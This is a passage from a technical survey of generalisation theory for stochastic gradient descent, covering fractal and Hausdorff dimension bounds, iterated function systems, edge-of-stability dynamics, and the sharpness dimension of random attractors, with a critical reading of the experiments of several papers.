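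The stable model has a different problem when steps are small. As the step size shrinks with the training set fixed, more and more noise terms of finite variance add up over any short stretch of the path. By the ordinary central limit theorem, their sum becomes Gaussian, so the natural limit has Brownian noise and an index of 2 for any network.

Recent work has tried to correct the equations. *Modified Equations for Stochastic Optimization* (2025) notes that the usual equation treats every future example as new. For SGD that samples a finite dataset without replacement, it replaces Brownian motion with a different driving process. *Stochastic learning flow* (2026) instead derives equations for the means and covariances of the weights at a finite step size. These work at intermediate levels of batch noise, but at higher levels their errors grow as the tail of the loss distribution gets heavier.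 There is therefore some non-Gaussian behaviour to explain, though a heavy tail in the losses does not show that the driving process is alpha-stable.

### From a path to separate iterates

A recorded run is a finite set, so it has dimension 0 even if the continuous model is perfect. Şimşekli and colleagues connect successive iterates with straight segments to get a continuous path, but that path has dimension 1 as long as the weights move at all, whether the noise has $\alpha=2$ or $\alpha=1$. The stable model can describe the iterates only at scales larger than a typical step.

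The available range of scales is fairly small. One epoch on CIFAR-10 has about 1,560 steps with batches of 32, and about 195 with batches of 256. For Brownian noise, the typical distance travelled grows like the square root of the number of steps, so the distance travelled in a whole epoch is only about 40 times the length of one step with the smaller batches, and about 14 times with the larger ones.

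Hodgkinson, Simsekli and colleagues (2021), in *Generalization Bounds using Lower Tail Exponents in Stochastic Optimizers*, therefore looked for a quantity defined for discrete steps. Their lower tail exponent is the $\alpha$ in

$$P\bigl(\|W_{k+1}-w\|\le r\mid W_k=w\bigr)\approx c\,r^\alpha\qquad\text{as }r\to0.$$

This exponent describes how likely very short steps are, whereas the usual tail index describes how likely very long ones are. A smaller exponent means the iterates cluster more tightly.

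The exponent enters through the Fernique-Talagrand functional, a refined form of chaining that measures clustering at all scales. For a set $W$ and a cut-off $\rho$, it is

$$\gamma_2^\rho(W)=\inf_\mu\sup_{w\in W}\frac1\rho\int_0^\rho\sqrt{\log\frac1{\mu(B_r(w))}}\,dr,$$

where $\mu$ ranges over probability distributions on $W$ and $B_r(w)$ is the ball of radius $r$ around $w$. The functional can be positive for a finite set. Hodgkinson and colleagues bound the worst-case gap by this functional divided by $\sqrt n$, plus a term for the total mutual information. If training near a minimum resembles a random walk, the functional is at most of order $\sqrt\alpha$.

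The constants are far too large for a numerical guarantee. The general theorem for discrete steps contains the logarithm of $3^{d+2}$ under a square root. With 1.65 million weights and 50,000 examples, this term contributes about 6 to the bound, before further constants. Hodgkinson and colleagues suspect that the dependence on $d$ is avoidable, and they use the theorem only to predict a correlation.

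Hodgkinson and colleagues tested the prediction on MNIST and CIFAR-10, using fully connected networks with 5 and 7 layers and a convolutional network with 9 layers. They trained each network until it classified every training example correctly, then for 200 more iterations. They fitted a power law to the reciprocals of the step lengths. The exponent and the generalisation gap were positively correlated in every setting, with p-values between $10^{-12}$ and $10^{-4}$. The exponent also varied steadily with the ratio of step size to batch size, which is known to affect generalisation. They acknowledge that this ratio might explain the whole correlation, and that testing this would require changing the exponent without changing the usual training settings.

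The exponent is also not a discrete version of the path's dimension. It equals $d$ for a random walk with Gaussian steps in $d$ dimensions, while the corresponding Brownian path has dimension 2. Hodgkinson and colleagues show that the lower and upper exponents agree for a stable process in continuous time, where the average includes arbitrarily short times. But a single step with elliptically symmetric stable noise has a finite, positive density at zero, so its lower tail exponent is again $d$, however heavy the upper tail. In real SGD, only finitely many steps are possible from a given point, so the limit $r\to0$ is uninformative. The fitted values were far below $d$ and must therefore describe how much the step lengths varied over those 200 iterations.

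## Constant-step SGD as a random choice among maps

The stable model replaces SGD with a process in continuous time, and its bound has no formula for the tail index in terms of the step size, the batch size or the data. Camuto and colleagues avoid both problems by analysing the updates themselves. If $\hat R_i$ is the average loss on mini-batch $i$, then this mini-batch defines a map

$$h_i(w)=w-\eta\,\nabla\hat R_i(w)$$

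from the current weights to the next ones. There are only finitely many mini-batches, so SGD picks one of finitely many maps at random at each step and applies it. Such a set of maps, with a probability $p_i$ for each, is an iterated function system, which mathematicians have long used to construct fractals. Preconditioned SGD and stochastic Newton methods fit the same description with other maps.

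The choices have to be independent from step to step. The usual practice of shuffling the training set and going through it once per epoch therefore fits only if we treat a whole epoch as one map.

### Where the iterates settle

Let $L_i$ be the largest factor by which $h_i$ can increase the distance between two weight vectors. The system contracts on average if

$$\sum_i p_i\log L_i<0.$$

Some of the maps may expand distances, as long as the maps contract them on average. If two runs start from different weights and use the same mini-batches, the distance between them after $k$ steps is at most the initial distance times the product of the Lipschitz constants of the $k$ maps applied. By the law of large numbers, this product shrinks exponentially. The distribution of $w_k$ therefore converges to a unique stationary distribution $\mu$, whatever the starting point. If we draw $w$ from $\mu$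 and apply a random map, the result again has distribution $\mu$. When every map is a contraction, the convergence is geometric by a theorem of Hutchinson, which *Convergence of Markov Chains for Constant Step-size Stochastic Gradient Descent* (2024) applies to SGD.

The step size has to stay constant. Camuto and colleagues point out that if it decays like $c/k$, the iterates on a simple quadratic problem converge to the minimum, so the limit is a single point.

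Contraction on average is a reasonable assumption for regularised linear models but not for neural networks. Swapping two hidden units in the same layer does not change the loss, so a run that starts from the swapped weights and uses the same mini-batches remains a swapped copy of the original run. If the system contracts on average, the two runs converge to each other, so the two units must end up with the same weights. The same holds for every pair of units in the layer, so in the long run the layer could compute no more than a single unit.

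Without contraction, the stationary distribution need not be unique. *Convergence of Markov Chains for Constant Step-size Stochastic Gradient Descent* studies non-convex losses that are sums of functions that each depend on a single weight. For these losses, the space of weights can contain several separate regions that SGD never leaves once it enters, each with its own stationary distribution.

### Two training examples and one weight

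The smallest example in the work of Camuto and colleagues has one weight and two training examples, with losses $w^2/2$ and $w^2/2-w$. The gradients are $w$ and $w-1$, so with one example per update the two maps are

$$h_1(w)=(1-\eta)w,\qquad h_2(w)=(1-\eta)w+\eta.$$

The first map moves the weight towards 0 and the second moves it towards 1. Both multiply distances by $1-\eta$. The average loss has its minimum at ½, but with a constant step size the weight keeps moving back and forth.

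At $\eta=2/3$, both maps shrink distances by a factor of 3. They send the interval from 0 to 1 onto its left third and its right third, so repeated updates remove middle thirds as in the construction of the Cantor set. The stationary distribution is therefore supported on that set, whose dimension is about 0.63, and the weight never comes closer than 1/6 to the minimum. In base 3, each update adds a 0 or 2 in front of the digits of $w$, so the digits of a late iterate record the order in which the run used the two examples.

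At $\eta=1/2$, the same thing happens in base 2. The two images, from 0 to 1/2 and from 1/2 to 1, just touch, and the stationary distribution is uniform on the interval. At $\eta=1/3$, the images run from 0 to 2/3 and from 1/3 to 1. They overlap, so the iterates still fill the interval, but a weight in the middle third could have come from a step on either example.

Camuto and colleagues saw a similar change in a linear regression with two weights and five data points. The stationary distribution looked dense at small step sizes and fractal at larger ones.

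### Entropy divided by contraction

The dimension of the stationary distribution depends on how many different histories a run can have and how strongly the maps shrink. Let

$$H=\sum_i p_i\log\frac1{p_i},\qquad \chi=-\sum_i p_i\int\log\|J_i(w)\|\,d\mu(w),$$

where $J_i(w)=I-\eta\nabla^2\hat R_i(w)$ is the Jacobian of $h_i$ and $\|J_i(w)\|$ is the largest factor by which it stretches any vector. $H$ is the entropy of the choice of mini-batch, and $\chi$ is the average log contraction.

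A run of $k$ steps has about $e^{kH}$ typical sequences of mini-batches. If $m$ mini-batches are equally likely, this is just the number of sequences, $m^k$. Each sequence shrinks a small region by a factor of about $e^{-k\chi}$, so about $e^{kH}$ balls of radius $e^{-k\chi}$ cover nearly all of the distribution. Dividing the logarithm of the count by the logarithm of one over the radius gives

$$\dim_H\mu\le\frac H\chi.$$

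The dimension of a distribution here means the smallest Hausdorff dimension of a set with probability 1. Rams proved the general theorem in *Dimension estimates for invariant measures of contracting-on-average iterated function systems*. He also proved equality when each map stretches all directions equally at any given point and the images of the maps stay apart.

In the two-example problem, $H=\log 2$ and $\chi=\log\frac1{1-\eta}$. The table compares the formula with the actual dimension.

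| Step size | Factor by which distances shrink | Formula | Actual dimension |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2/3 | 1/3 | 0.63 | 0.63 |
| 1/2 | 1/2 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.382 | 0.618 | 1.44 | 0.9957 |
| 1/3 | 2/3 | 1.71 | 1 |
| 1/100 | 99/100 | 69 | 1 |

The formula is exact when the images do not overlap. When they do overlap, it counts a separate ball for every history, even though many balls cover the same weights. Its value can then exceed the number of parameters, and the excess is largest for small steps.

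*Self-similar sets and measures on the line* (Varjú, 2021) surveys recent proofs that, when the images overlap, the dimension for this family is the smaller of 1 and the formula's value, unless two different sequences of updates have exactly the same effect. No two different sequences have the same effect at step size 1/3 or 1/100.

At step size 0.382, the shrinking factor is $(\sqrt5-1)/2$, the reciprocal of the golden ratio, and some different sequences of examples produce the same map. For instance, using the first example twice and then the second has the same effect as using the second twice and then the first. Nicol, Sidorov and Broomhead (2000), in *On the Fine Structure of Stationary Measures in Systems Which Contract-on-Average*, give 0.9957 as the dimension of the stationary measure in this case. They also improve the general bound by counting distinct compositions of maps instead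 of sequences.

### The bound for a random late iterate

The support of a stationary distribution can be much larger than the distribution's dimension suggests. Nicol and colleagues consider the maps $2x+1$ and $x/16+1$, each chosen with probability ½. The first expands distances, but the pair contracts on average. The formula gives a dimension of at most 2/3, yet the distribution spreads over the half-line from 1 upwards, which no finite number of balls can cover.

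Camuto and colleagues therefore replace the full support with a bounded set that has probability close to 1 and whose box dimension is barely larger than $\dim_H\mu$. They prove that such a set exists if, around almost every point, the probability of a ball of radius $r$ scales as a power of $r$ as $r \to 0$. This condition is weaker than the one Şimşekli and colleagues used, because the exponent may vary from point to point.

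The rest of the proof is a covering argument with the coupling constant $M$. Assume that the loss is $L$-Lipschitz in the weights and that its values are not too spread out. Then, for sufficiently large $n$ and with probability at least $1-2\zeta$ over the training set and a weight vector $W$ drawn from $\mu$,

$$|\hat R_S(W)-R(W)|\le8\nu\sqrt{\frac{\dim_H\mu\,\log^2(nL^2)+\log(13M/\zeta)}{n}}.$$

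Here $\nu$ measures the spread of the loss and is ½ for a loss between 0 and 1. The guarantee covers one random late iterate instead of the worst iterate on the trajectory, because the proof discards a set of small probability. As in the earlier theorems, nobody knows how large $n$ has to be.

For a loss between 0 and 1, $n=50{,}000$, $L=10$, $M=1$ and 95% confidence, the formula gives 0.34 at dimension 1.5 and reaches 1 at a dimension of about 13. This leaves open whether $H/\chi$ can be that small for a model people actually train.

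### Least squares and other analytical cases

With $H/\chi$ in place of the dimension, the bound depends on the step size, the mini-batches and the curvature of the loss. Camuto and colleagues work it out for several standard problems. The simplest is least squares with a penalty on large weights, where the loss is

$$\ell(w,z_i)=\tfrac12(a_i^\top w-y_i)^2+\tfrac\lambda2\|w\|^2$$

for an input $a_i$ and a label $y_i$. The map for mini-batch $i$ is

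$$h_i(w)=\bigl((1-\eta\lambda)I-\eta A_i\bigr)w+q_i,$$

where $A_i$ is the average of $a_ja_j^\top$ over the mini-batch, and the vector $q_i$ contains the labels. If $\eta$ is below $1/(\max_i\|a_i\|^2+\lambda)$, all eigenvalues of the matrix in front of $w$ lie between 0 and $1-\eta\lambda$, so the map shrinks every distance by at least the factor $1-\eta\lambda$. With the training set divided into $n/b$ fixed mini-batches, the entropy is at most $\log(n/b)$. Hence

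$$\dim_H\mu\le\frac{\log(n/b)}{\log\frac1{1-\eta\lambda}}.$$

The dimension bound falls as the step size or the batch size rises. For $n/b=10$ and $\eta\lambda=0.01$ it is about 229, so it is useless for a model with fewer than 229 parameters. With the numbers used above, a dimension of 229 gives a generalisation bound of 4.2, although the loss cannot exceed 1. With 500 mini-batches of 100 examples, the generalisation bound falls below 1 only if $\eta\lambda$ is above about 0.38, which means that the penalty alone must shrink the weights by about 38% at every step.

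The values are large partly because the norm measures only the direction that shrinks most slowly. If there are more weights than examples in a mini-batch, some direction is orthogonal to every input in the batch, and only the penalty shrinks the weights in that direction. Directions orthogonal to every training input have no gradient noise, so the weights there decay to zero and add nothing to the dimension, but these directions still keep the norm at $1-\eta\lambda$.

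The entropy also depends strongly on how mini-batches are drawn. With 50,000 examples, 500 fixed mini-batches and $\eta\lambda=0.01$, the bound on the dimension is about 618. If each update instead draws any 100 of the 50,000 examples, the entropy rises from 6.2 to about 718 nats and the bound to about 71,000, though the two procedures would presumably produce very similar models.

The labels appear only in $q_i$, which affects neither $H$ nor $\chi$. The formula therefore gives the same value for correct and random labels, even though random labels can produce a far larger generalisation gap. For least squares, only the other quantities in the theorem, such as $M$ and $\nu$, could account for the difference.

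For logistic regression, Camuto and colleagues require every input to be shorter than $2\sqrt\lambda$, which means a penalty $\lambda$ above 0.25 for inputs of length 1. This condition results from a sign error in their proof, which adds the curvature of the logistic loss to the Jacobian, whereas a gradient step subtracts it. With the correct sign and small enough steps, logistic regression satisfies the same bound as least squares.

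Their bound for a network with one hidden layer replaces $\lambda$ with $\lambda-C$, where $C$ depends on the prediction errors, the output weights and the size of the inputs. The penalty $\lambda$ must therefore exceed $C$. They do not expect a small penalty to be enough for large data sets and wide networks.

The formula works best for a stochastic Newton method, which multiplies each mini-batch gradient by the inverse of that mini-batch's Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives. On least squares, every map has the form $(1-\eta)w+q_i$ and shrinks distances equally in all directions. With a step size of ½ and 500 mini-batches, the dimension is at most 9, whatever the number of parameters, and the generalisation bound is about 0.83, again with $M=1$.

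### Full-batch training and the coupling constant

With $b=n$ there is only one map, so the entropy is zero. If the map contracts, training converges to a single point, which has dimension 0. Camuto and colleagues warn that this does not guarantee a small gap, because training is then deterministic given the data and $M$ may be infinite. They expect more randomness in the algorithm to weaken the dependence on the data, so larger batches would reduce the dimension but increase $M$. They leave this trade-off for future work. The theorem also excludes dimension 0, since it requires the dimension to be large compared with $\log\log n/\log n$.

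Full-batch training can still generalise well when $M$ is infinite. *Generalization as Dynamical Robustness* proves that an optimiser, whether random or deterministic, is algorithmically stable if it contracts at rate $\lambda$, meaning that replacing one training example changes any loss by an amount of order $1/(\lambda n)$.

For a penalised convex loss with gradients of length at most $L$, replacing one of the $n$ examples changes a full-batch step by at most $2\eta L/n$, and each later step shrinks the difference by the factor $1-\eta\lambda$. The changes form a geometric series, so the final weights move by at most $2L/(\lambda n)$. The loss on any example therefore changes by at most $2L^2/(\lambda n)$, which also bounds the expected gap. For $L=10$, $n=50{,}000$ and $\lambda=0.1$, this bound is 0.04.

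The same argument works on average for SGD with random mini-batches. For ten mini-batches and the same $\eta\lambda$, the dimension-based formula gives 4.2. So when every map contracts, the assumption behind the dimension bound already implies a much better bound that doesn't involve entropy, dimension or a coupling constant. The dimension could still be useful when some maps expand and the system contracts only on average, because the stability argument then fails.

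### The neural-network experiments

Camuto and colleagues tested whether the formula predicts the gap of real networks. They could not evaluate the term with $M$, so they assumed it was negligible. They also left out the entropy and computed only

$$Q=\frac1{\mathbb E\,\log\|J_i(w)\|},$$

with the expectation over mini-batches and late iterates. In the formula, the bound on the dimension is $-HQ$.

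The researchers trained fully connected networks and convolutional networks based on VGG11 and VGG16 on CIFAR-10, SVHN and the Boston house-price data. They used a batch size of 50 or 100 and trained most architectures with 26 step sizes between 0.0075 and 0.26. They trained the classifiers to 100% training accuracy and a training loss below 0.0005. They then ran 200 more updates on each network and estimated the norm for 50 mini-batches at each of these iterates.

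The Jacobian of a typical network had about 20 million rows and columns, which made it too large to store. Power iteration can estimate its norm without storing it. The method starts with a random vector $v$. Each step computes the product of the Hessian and $v$ by backpropagation, replaces $v$ with $v-\eta\nabla^2\hat R_i(w)v$, and rescales it to length 1. The length of $v$ before each rescaling converges to the norm if one eigenvalue of the Jacobian is larger in absolute value than all the others.

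The difference between training and test loss rose with $Q$ for every architecture, with p-values well below 0.001. Camuto and colleagues take this as evidence that their bound is informative.

The correlation between $Q$ and the generalisation gap could support the formula only if the plots show the absolute value of $Q$ for contracting maps. If the maps contract on average, $Q$ is negative and the dimension bound is proportional to $-Q$, so a gap that rises with $Q$ would be smaller where the bound is larger. If $Q$ is positive, the maps do not contract on average, and the formula gives a negative dimension.

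For large networks with ReLU units, contraction is unlikely. With the other layers fixed, the outputs are locally linear in the weights of one layer. A mini-batch of 100 images with ten classes has only 1,000 outputs, while a layer in the fully connected CIFAR-10 networks has about 4.2 million weights. The weights can therefore change slightly in some directions without affecting any output, and the loss has no curvature in those directions. Without weight decay, which the listed settings do not include, the norm is at least 1.

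The experiments thus probably show that the gap is smaller when the maps expand more. In a later test on a small MNIST network, Tuci and colleagues found a weak negative correlation between the average log norm and the gap, which is in the same direction.

The dependence on the step size is also uncertain. On the housing data, $Q$ fell as the step size rose, and Camuto and colleagues take this as support for their analysis, in which larger steps mean a lower dimension. The results were inconclusive for classifiers trained with cross-entropy, probably because the curvature of cross-entropy nearly vanishes once the network assigns almost all the probability to the correct labels. The norm is then close to 1 and its logarithm close to 0, so small errors in the norm change $Q$ a lot.

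When the fit is this good, the theory may describe the wrong object. If the gradient is zero on every mini-batch, every map leaves the weights unchanged, so they stay at a single point, which has dimension 0 whatever the entropy and the norms are.

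## Training that never settles: random attractors

Average contraction fails if the updates keep stretching some direction, as they often do at ordinary step sizes. This can happen without mini-batch noise. In *Gradient Descent on Neural Networks Typically Occurs at the Edge of Stability*, Cohen, Kaur and colleagues (2021) trained networks on the full batch at every step, and the weights still oscillated.

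### The edge of stability

Along a direction in which the loss is quadratic with curvature $a$, a gradient step of size $\eta$ multiplies the distance from the minimum by $1-\eta a$. The distance shrinks if $a$ is between 0 and $2/\eta$. If $a$ exceeds $2/\eta$, the weight jumps back and forth across the minimum and lands further away each time. For a loss with curvatures 20 and 1, gradient descent converges at step size 0.09 and diverges at 0.11.

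In a network, the curvatures are the eigenvalues of the Hessian, and they change during training. Cohen and colleagues call the largest eigenvalue the sharpness and found that it tends to rise until it reaches $2/\eta$, where $\eta$ is the step size. In one experiment, they trained a network with two hidden layers of 200 tanh units on 5,000 CIFAR-10 images with $\eta = 0.01$, so $2/\eta$ was 200. When the sharpness passed 200, the weights began to oscillate along the top eigenvector with growing amplitude, and about 215 steps later the loss jumped. Training did not diverge, however, and the sharpness stayed at or just above 200 while the loss continued to fall unevenly, a regime called the edge of stability.

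Smaller steps mostly just raise the threshold. When Cohen and colleagues cut the step size from 2/200 to 2/300, the sharpness immediately started rising again. For a VGG network trained on CIFAR-10 with infinitesimal steps, the sharpness rose from 6.3 to 2,227.6, so staying below the threshold would require a step size under 0.0009. In *Non-Euclidean Gradient Descent Operates at the Edge of Stability*, Islamov, Crawshaw and colleagues extend the phenomenon to methods that measure steps in other norms.

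With mini-batches, the sharpness does not level off at $2/\eta$, so the edge needs another definition. Cai, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Does LLM Pre-Training Typically Occur at the Edge of Stability?*, replaced the loss with its local quadratic approximation and looked for the critical step size, at which SGD or AdamW would diverge on it. They did this at over 3,000 checkpoints from more than 100 pretraining runs of language models with 43 to 787 million parameters. The actual step size was often close to the critical one, but not with small batches or after a large enough cut in the step size. Negative curvature was always present, although after warm-up it was at most a tenth as large as the greatest positive curvature. In a direction of curvature $-c$, a gradient step multiplies distances by $1+\eta c$, which is above 1 at every step size, so average contraction fails even away from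 the edge.

Stretching in some directions does not prove that training never settles. *Understanding Edge-of-Stability Training Dynamics with a Minimalist Example* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2022) constructed a simple function on which gradient descent shows edge-of-stability behaviour and then converges to a point with sharpness just below $2/\eta$. Large networks may behave differently. *Neural Network Weights Do Not Converge to Stationary Points* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2022) found that a ResNet-101 trained on ImageNet and a Transformer-XL language model never reached weights with zero gradient, even though the training loss stabilised.

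### Lyapunov exponents and Lyapunov dimension

To find out whether nearby runs eventually separate, we multiply the Jacobians of all the updates and take the singular values of the product. The logarithm of the $k$-th singular value, divided by the number of steps, tends to the $k$-th Lyapunov exponent $\lambda_k$. If $\lambda_1$ is positive and the weights stay bounded, the dynamics are chaotic, because tiny differences between runs grow exponentially until the bound on the weights limits them.

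Suppose there are three weights, with exponents 0.4, −0.1 and −0.6. After $t$ steps, a small ball of radius $r$ has become an ellipsoid with half-axes of about $re^{0.4t}$, $re^{-0.1t}$ and $re^{-0.6t}$. Covering it with balls of radius $re^{-0.6t}$, the shortest half-axis, takes about $e^{t}$ balls along the first axis and $e^{0.5t}$ along the second, or $e^{1.5t}$ in all. The number of balls has grown by a factor of $e^{1.5t}$ while their radius has shrunk by a factor of $e^{0.6t}$, which suggests a dimension of $1.5/0.6=2.5$.

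The Kaplan-Yorke formula gives this number directly. Let $j$ be the largest index for which $\lambda_1+\dots+\lambda_j$ is not negative. The Lyapunov dimension is

$$D=j+\frac{\lambda_1+\dots+\lambda_j}{|\lambda_{j+1}|},$$

here $2+0.3/0.6=2.5$. Areas can grow at the rate 0.3, but volumes shrink at the same rate, so the set is too thin to fill three dimensions.

The same balance can keep the dimension low in a large network. If ten directions expand at the rate 0.1 and all others contract at 0.05, then twenty contracting directions cancel the expansion, and $D$ is 30 whether there are a hundred weights or a million. But if the others contract at only 0.00001, it takes 100,000 of them to cancel the expansion, and $D$ is 100,010.

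In *Fractal basin geometry and the limits to predictability and reproducibility*, Ly and Gong (2025) calculated all four Lyapunov exponents for a network with one input, two tanh units and four weights. They trained it on eight data points using full-batch gradient descent with step size 2.7. Many runs approach the plane on which the two hidden units have equal weights, then move chaotically within it. The exponents are 0.1192 and −0.1039 within the plane and −0.0190 and −0.1811 across it. The formula gives a Lyapunov dimension of 2.96 when all four are included, although a set inside a plane has a dimension of at most 2. The Lyapunov dimension can therefore be well above the real one.

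### An attractor for each list of mini-batches

To describe SGD as a random dynamical system, we take an infinite list $\omega$ of mini-batches that extends into both the past and the future. New noise keeps moving the weights, so they usually don't converge to a fixed set. We can, however, fix the list, start at time $-t$ from a bounded set of weights, and apply the listed updates up to time 0. The random pullback attractor $\mathcal A(\omega)$ is the compact set that the resulting weights approach as $t$ goes to infinity, whichever bounded set we start from. The next update maps it exactly onto the attractor for the list shifted by one place.

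A unique attractor exists if the updates are continuous and there is a bounded absorbing set, which may depend on $\omega$. A set is absorbing if any bounded set of starting points, started early enough, ends up inside it by time 0.

In the contracting example that produced the Cantor set, each list of training examples brings all starting points to the same weight, so the pullback attractor is a single point. The Cantor set is the set of these points over all lists. A pullback attractor contains the weights that different starting points reach at one moment. A trajectory instead follows one starting point over time. A bound over $\mathcal A(\omega)$ therefore covers the current network but not the earlier checkpoints, which belong to the attractors of earlier moments.

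The attractor can also contain weights at which hardly any run ends. For example, a loss with one weight can have two minima with a hump between them. With small steps, practically every run converges to one of the minima. But each step maps any interval of weights that contains both minima onto an interval that also contains both, so the attractor is the whole interval between them, which has dimension 1.

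### The sharpness dimension and its theorem

Tuci and colleagues adapt the Kaplan-Yorke formula to this attractor. Let $\sigma_1\ge\dots\ge\sigma_d$ be the singular values of the Jacobian of one update, and define

$$\lambda_k=\mathbb E\Bigl[\sup_{w\in\mathcal A(\omega)}\log\sigma_k(\omega,w)\Bigr].$$

Let $j^*$ be the largest index for which $\lambda_1+\dots+\lambda_{j^*}\ge0$. The sharpness dimension is

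$$\dim_S\mathcal A=j^*+\frac{\lambda_1+\dots+\lambda_{j^*}}{|\lambda_{j^*+1}|}$$

for $1\le j^*<d$. It is 0 if $\lambda_1<0$, and $d$ if $j^*=d$.

For SGD, the singular values are $|1-\eta\alpha|$, where $\alpha$ is an eigenvalue of the mini-batch Hessian. Eigenvalues below 0 or above $2/\eta$ add to the sum, and those in between subtract from it. Two networks with the same sharpness can therefore have very different dimensions, depending on how many directions contract and how strongly.

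Unlike Kaplan-Yorke, the definition uses single steps instead of long products and takes the worst point of the attractor separately for each $k$. Tuci and colleagues prove that long-run exponents never give a larger dimension, but they can give a much smaller one. Suppose one mini-batch doubles distances along the first axis and quarters them along the second, another does the reverse, and both are equally likely. Distances along each axis shrink by a factor of about 0.71 per step on average, so the attractor is a single point. But every step has singular values 2 and ¼, so the sharpness dimension is 1.5.

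The theorem states that, with probability at least $1-\zeta-\gamma$ and for all $\delta$ below an unknown threshold,

$$\sup_{w\in\mathcal A_S(\omega)}\bigl(R(w)-\hat R_S(w)\bigr)\le2L\delta+2B\sqrt{\frac{4\dim_S\mathcal A_S\,\log(1/\delta)}{n}}+\frac{I_\infty+\log(1/\zeta)+CB^2}{\sqrt n}.$$

Here $I_\infty$ is the total mutual information between the data and the attractor, and $C$ is an unspecified constant. The proof covers the attractor with small balls, which the updates turn into approximate ellipsoids, and counts the smaller balls needed to cover those ellipsoids. Repeating this shows that the box dimension is at most $\dim_S\mathcal A_S$. An earlier theorem for random sets then completes the proof.

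With 50,000 examples, a loss between 0 and 1, a Lipschitz constant of 10 and $\delta=1/2{,}236$, the dimension term alone reaches 1 when the dimension is about 405. The information term reaches 1 when the mutual information is 224 nats. A second version of the theorem replaces the mutual information with trajectory stability, but it bounds only the expected generalisation gap.

### Does the theorem cover trained networks?

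The theorem requires a bounded Lipschitz loss and a compact attractor. The update must be twice continuously differentiable, which rules out ReLU units, and no singular value may be zero anywhere on the attractor. The sum of all the $\lambda_k$ must also be negative, which means that the update contracts overall. This assumption is why the attractor has a lower dimension than the parameter space. Tuci and colleagues present the edge of stability as the regime in which the lower dimension is provable, but more expansion can only increase the sharpness dimension.

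The last condition, bounded distortion, requires lengths, areas and higher-dimensional volumes to grow at the same exponential rates from every point of the attractor. Gradient descent does not move from a stationary point, so every stationary point belongs to the attractor. Some lengths grow exponentially at a saddle point but none do at a stable minimum, so the condition excludes any loss that has both. The proof for random attractors uses this condition, but it may be unnecessary, since Hunt proved a similar bound for deterministic attractors without it in 1996.

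The MNIST networks in the experiments have ReLU units, no biases and no weight decay, and their training has no compact attractor. If all the weights into the second hidden layer are negative, that layer outputs zero for every image, so every gradient is zero and training leaves the weights unchanged. This holds however large the weights in the other layers are. An attractor would have to contain all of these networks, so it would be unbounded and therefore not compact.

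Even if we consider only ordinary starting points, the weights of these networks may never settle, because a network that classifies every training example correctly can usually reduce the cross-entropy further by enlarging its weights. Weight decay solves both problems, though training that starts from a distant point may still diverge if the steps are large, as in the four-weight network of Ly and Gong.

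Even if an attractor exists, a run may be too short to reach it. In a direction with small positive curvature $\alpha$, it takes about $1/(\eta\alpha)$ steps to reduce a distance by a factor of $e$. With $\eta=0.1$ and $\alpha=0.0001$, this is 100,000 steps, and a whole run of 250 passes through MNIST with batches of 100 is only 150,000 steps. Large networks have very many directions with curvature near zero.

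### Computing the spectrum

In practice, Tuci and colleagues take the weights from one checkpoint and average over mini-batches, rather than searching the attractor for its worst points. An exact decomposition of the Hessian is feasible for their smallest network, which has 12,960 weights and therefore a Hessian with 168 million entries. GPT-2 has 124 million weights, so its Hessian would have about $1.5\times10^{16}$ entries.

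For larger networks they use stochastic Lanczos quadrature, which needs only products of the Hessian with vectors. Each run starts from a random vector of plus and minus ones and computes 100 such products on one mini-batch. This gives a small matrix whose eigenvalues and eigenvectors are used to estimate how many of the Hessian's eigenvalues lie in each range. Computing one value of the dimension takes 500 runs, or 50,000 products. Accuracy matters for eigenvalues near zero, because a huge number of nearly flat directions can determine where the sum changes sign.

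Using single steps has a large effect here. The smallest network has 784 inputs and 16 units in its first hidden layer. On a batch of 100 images, the loss depends on each unit's incoming weights only through their products with those images, so it is exactly flat along at least 684 directions per unit. At least $16\times684=10{,}944$ singular values are therefore 1 or more, whatever the weights are, and the sharpness dimension is at least 84% of the parameter count. With the numbers used above, this puts the dimension term in the bound above 5. Other mini-batches would contract many of these directions, but only the long-run exponents reflect this.

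### Experiments with the sharpness dimension

A vacuous bound can still rank networks correctly. Tuci and colleagues used plain SGD and cross-entropy to train the small network (two hidden layers of 16 units) for 250 epochs at each combination of five step sizes and five batch sizes. The exact sharpness dimension had the strongest positive correlation with the generalisation gap, and the Lanczos estimate also did well. Measures based on the distances between 5,000 iterates did worse, as did $\lambda_1$ alone.

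The advantage was less clear for a five-layer network with 278,800 weights, trained for 100 epochs on the same grid. The sharpness dimension had the highest Kendall correlation over the whole grid. When only the step size or only the batch size varied, a dimension estimated from the last 5,000 training iterates did slightly better on average.

Another experiment looked at grokking, in which a network fits its training set early and generalises much later. A two-layer network with 32 hidden GELU units learned addition modulo 97 from 40% of the 9,409 possible pairs, trained for 20,000 epochs using SGD with momentum and weight decay. Across 100 checkpoints per run, the sharpness dimension correlated with the generalisation gap about as well as, or better than, the Hessian trace, the sharpness and a trajectory-based measure. In one run of a three-layer version, the sharpness dimension rose while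 test accuracy was improving slowly, dropped sharply when accuracy jumped, and rose again once accuracy reached 100%.

When the estimate changes during a run, it must be tracking the curvature at the current weights. The dimension of the attractor can't be changing, because it depends on the data and the algorithm, not on how far the run has got. Within a single run, any quantity that changes steadily will also correlate with a generalisation gap that changes steadily.

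The largest test used GPT-2 trained from scratch on WikiText-2, with 25 settings each for SGD and SGD with momentum and 36 for AdamW. Estimates of the sharpness dimension had the most consistent positive correlations with the gap across the three optimisers. The contrast was greatest under AdamW, where ordinary sharpness correlated strongly and negatively with the gap. The estimates use $|1-\eta\alpha|$ for all three optimisers, but this describes only plain SGD. AdamW rescales each weight's step and has momentum, which is why Cai and colleagues use a rescaled Hessian for it. The AdamW result is therefore evidence that a statistic of the Hessian's spectrum correlates with the gap, but it doesn't support the theorem about attractors.

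### Stable averages without convergence

Chaos is a problem for classical algorithmic stability too, because changing one training example can send the weights somewhere else entirely. Chandramoorthy, Loukas and colleagues (2022), in *On the generalization of learning algorithms that do not converge*, compare long-run averages instead. They assume that the average loss on an example $z$ over an infinitely long run is the same from almost every starting point, and write it as $\langle\ell_z\rangle_S$. An algorithm is statistically stable with coefficient $\beta$ if replacing one training example changes this average by at most $\beta$ for every $z$. For a loss between 0 and 1, the time-averaged gap is then, with probability at least $1-\zeta$, at most

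$$\beta+2(n\beta+1)\sqrt{\frac{\log(2/\zeta)}{2n}}.$$

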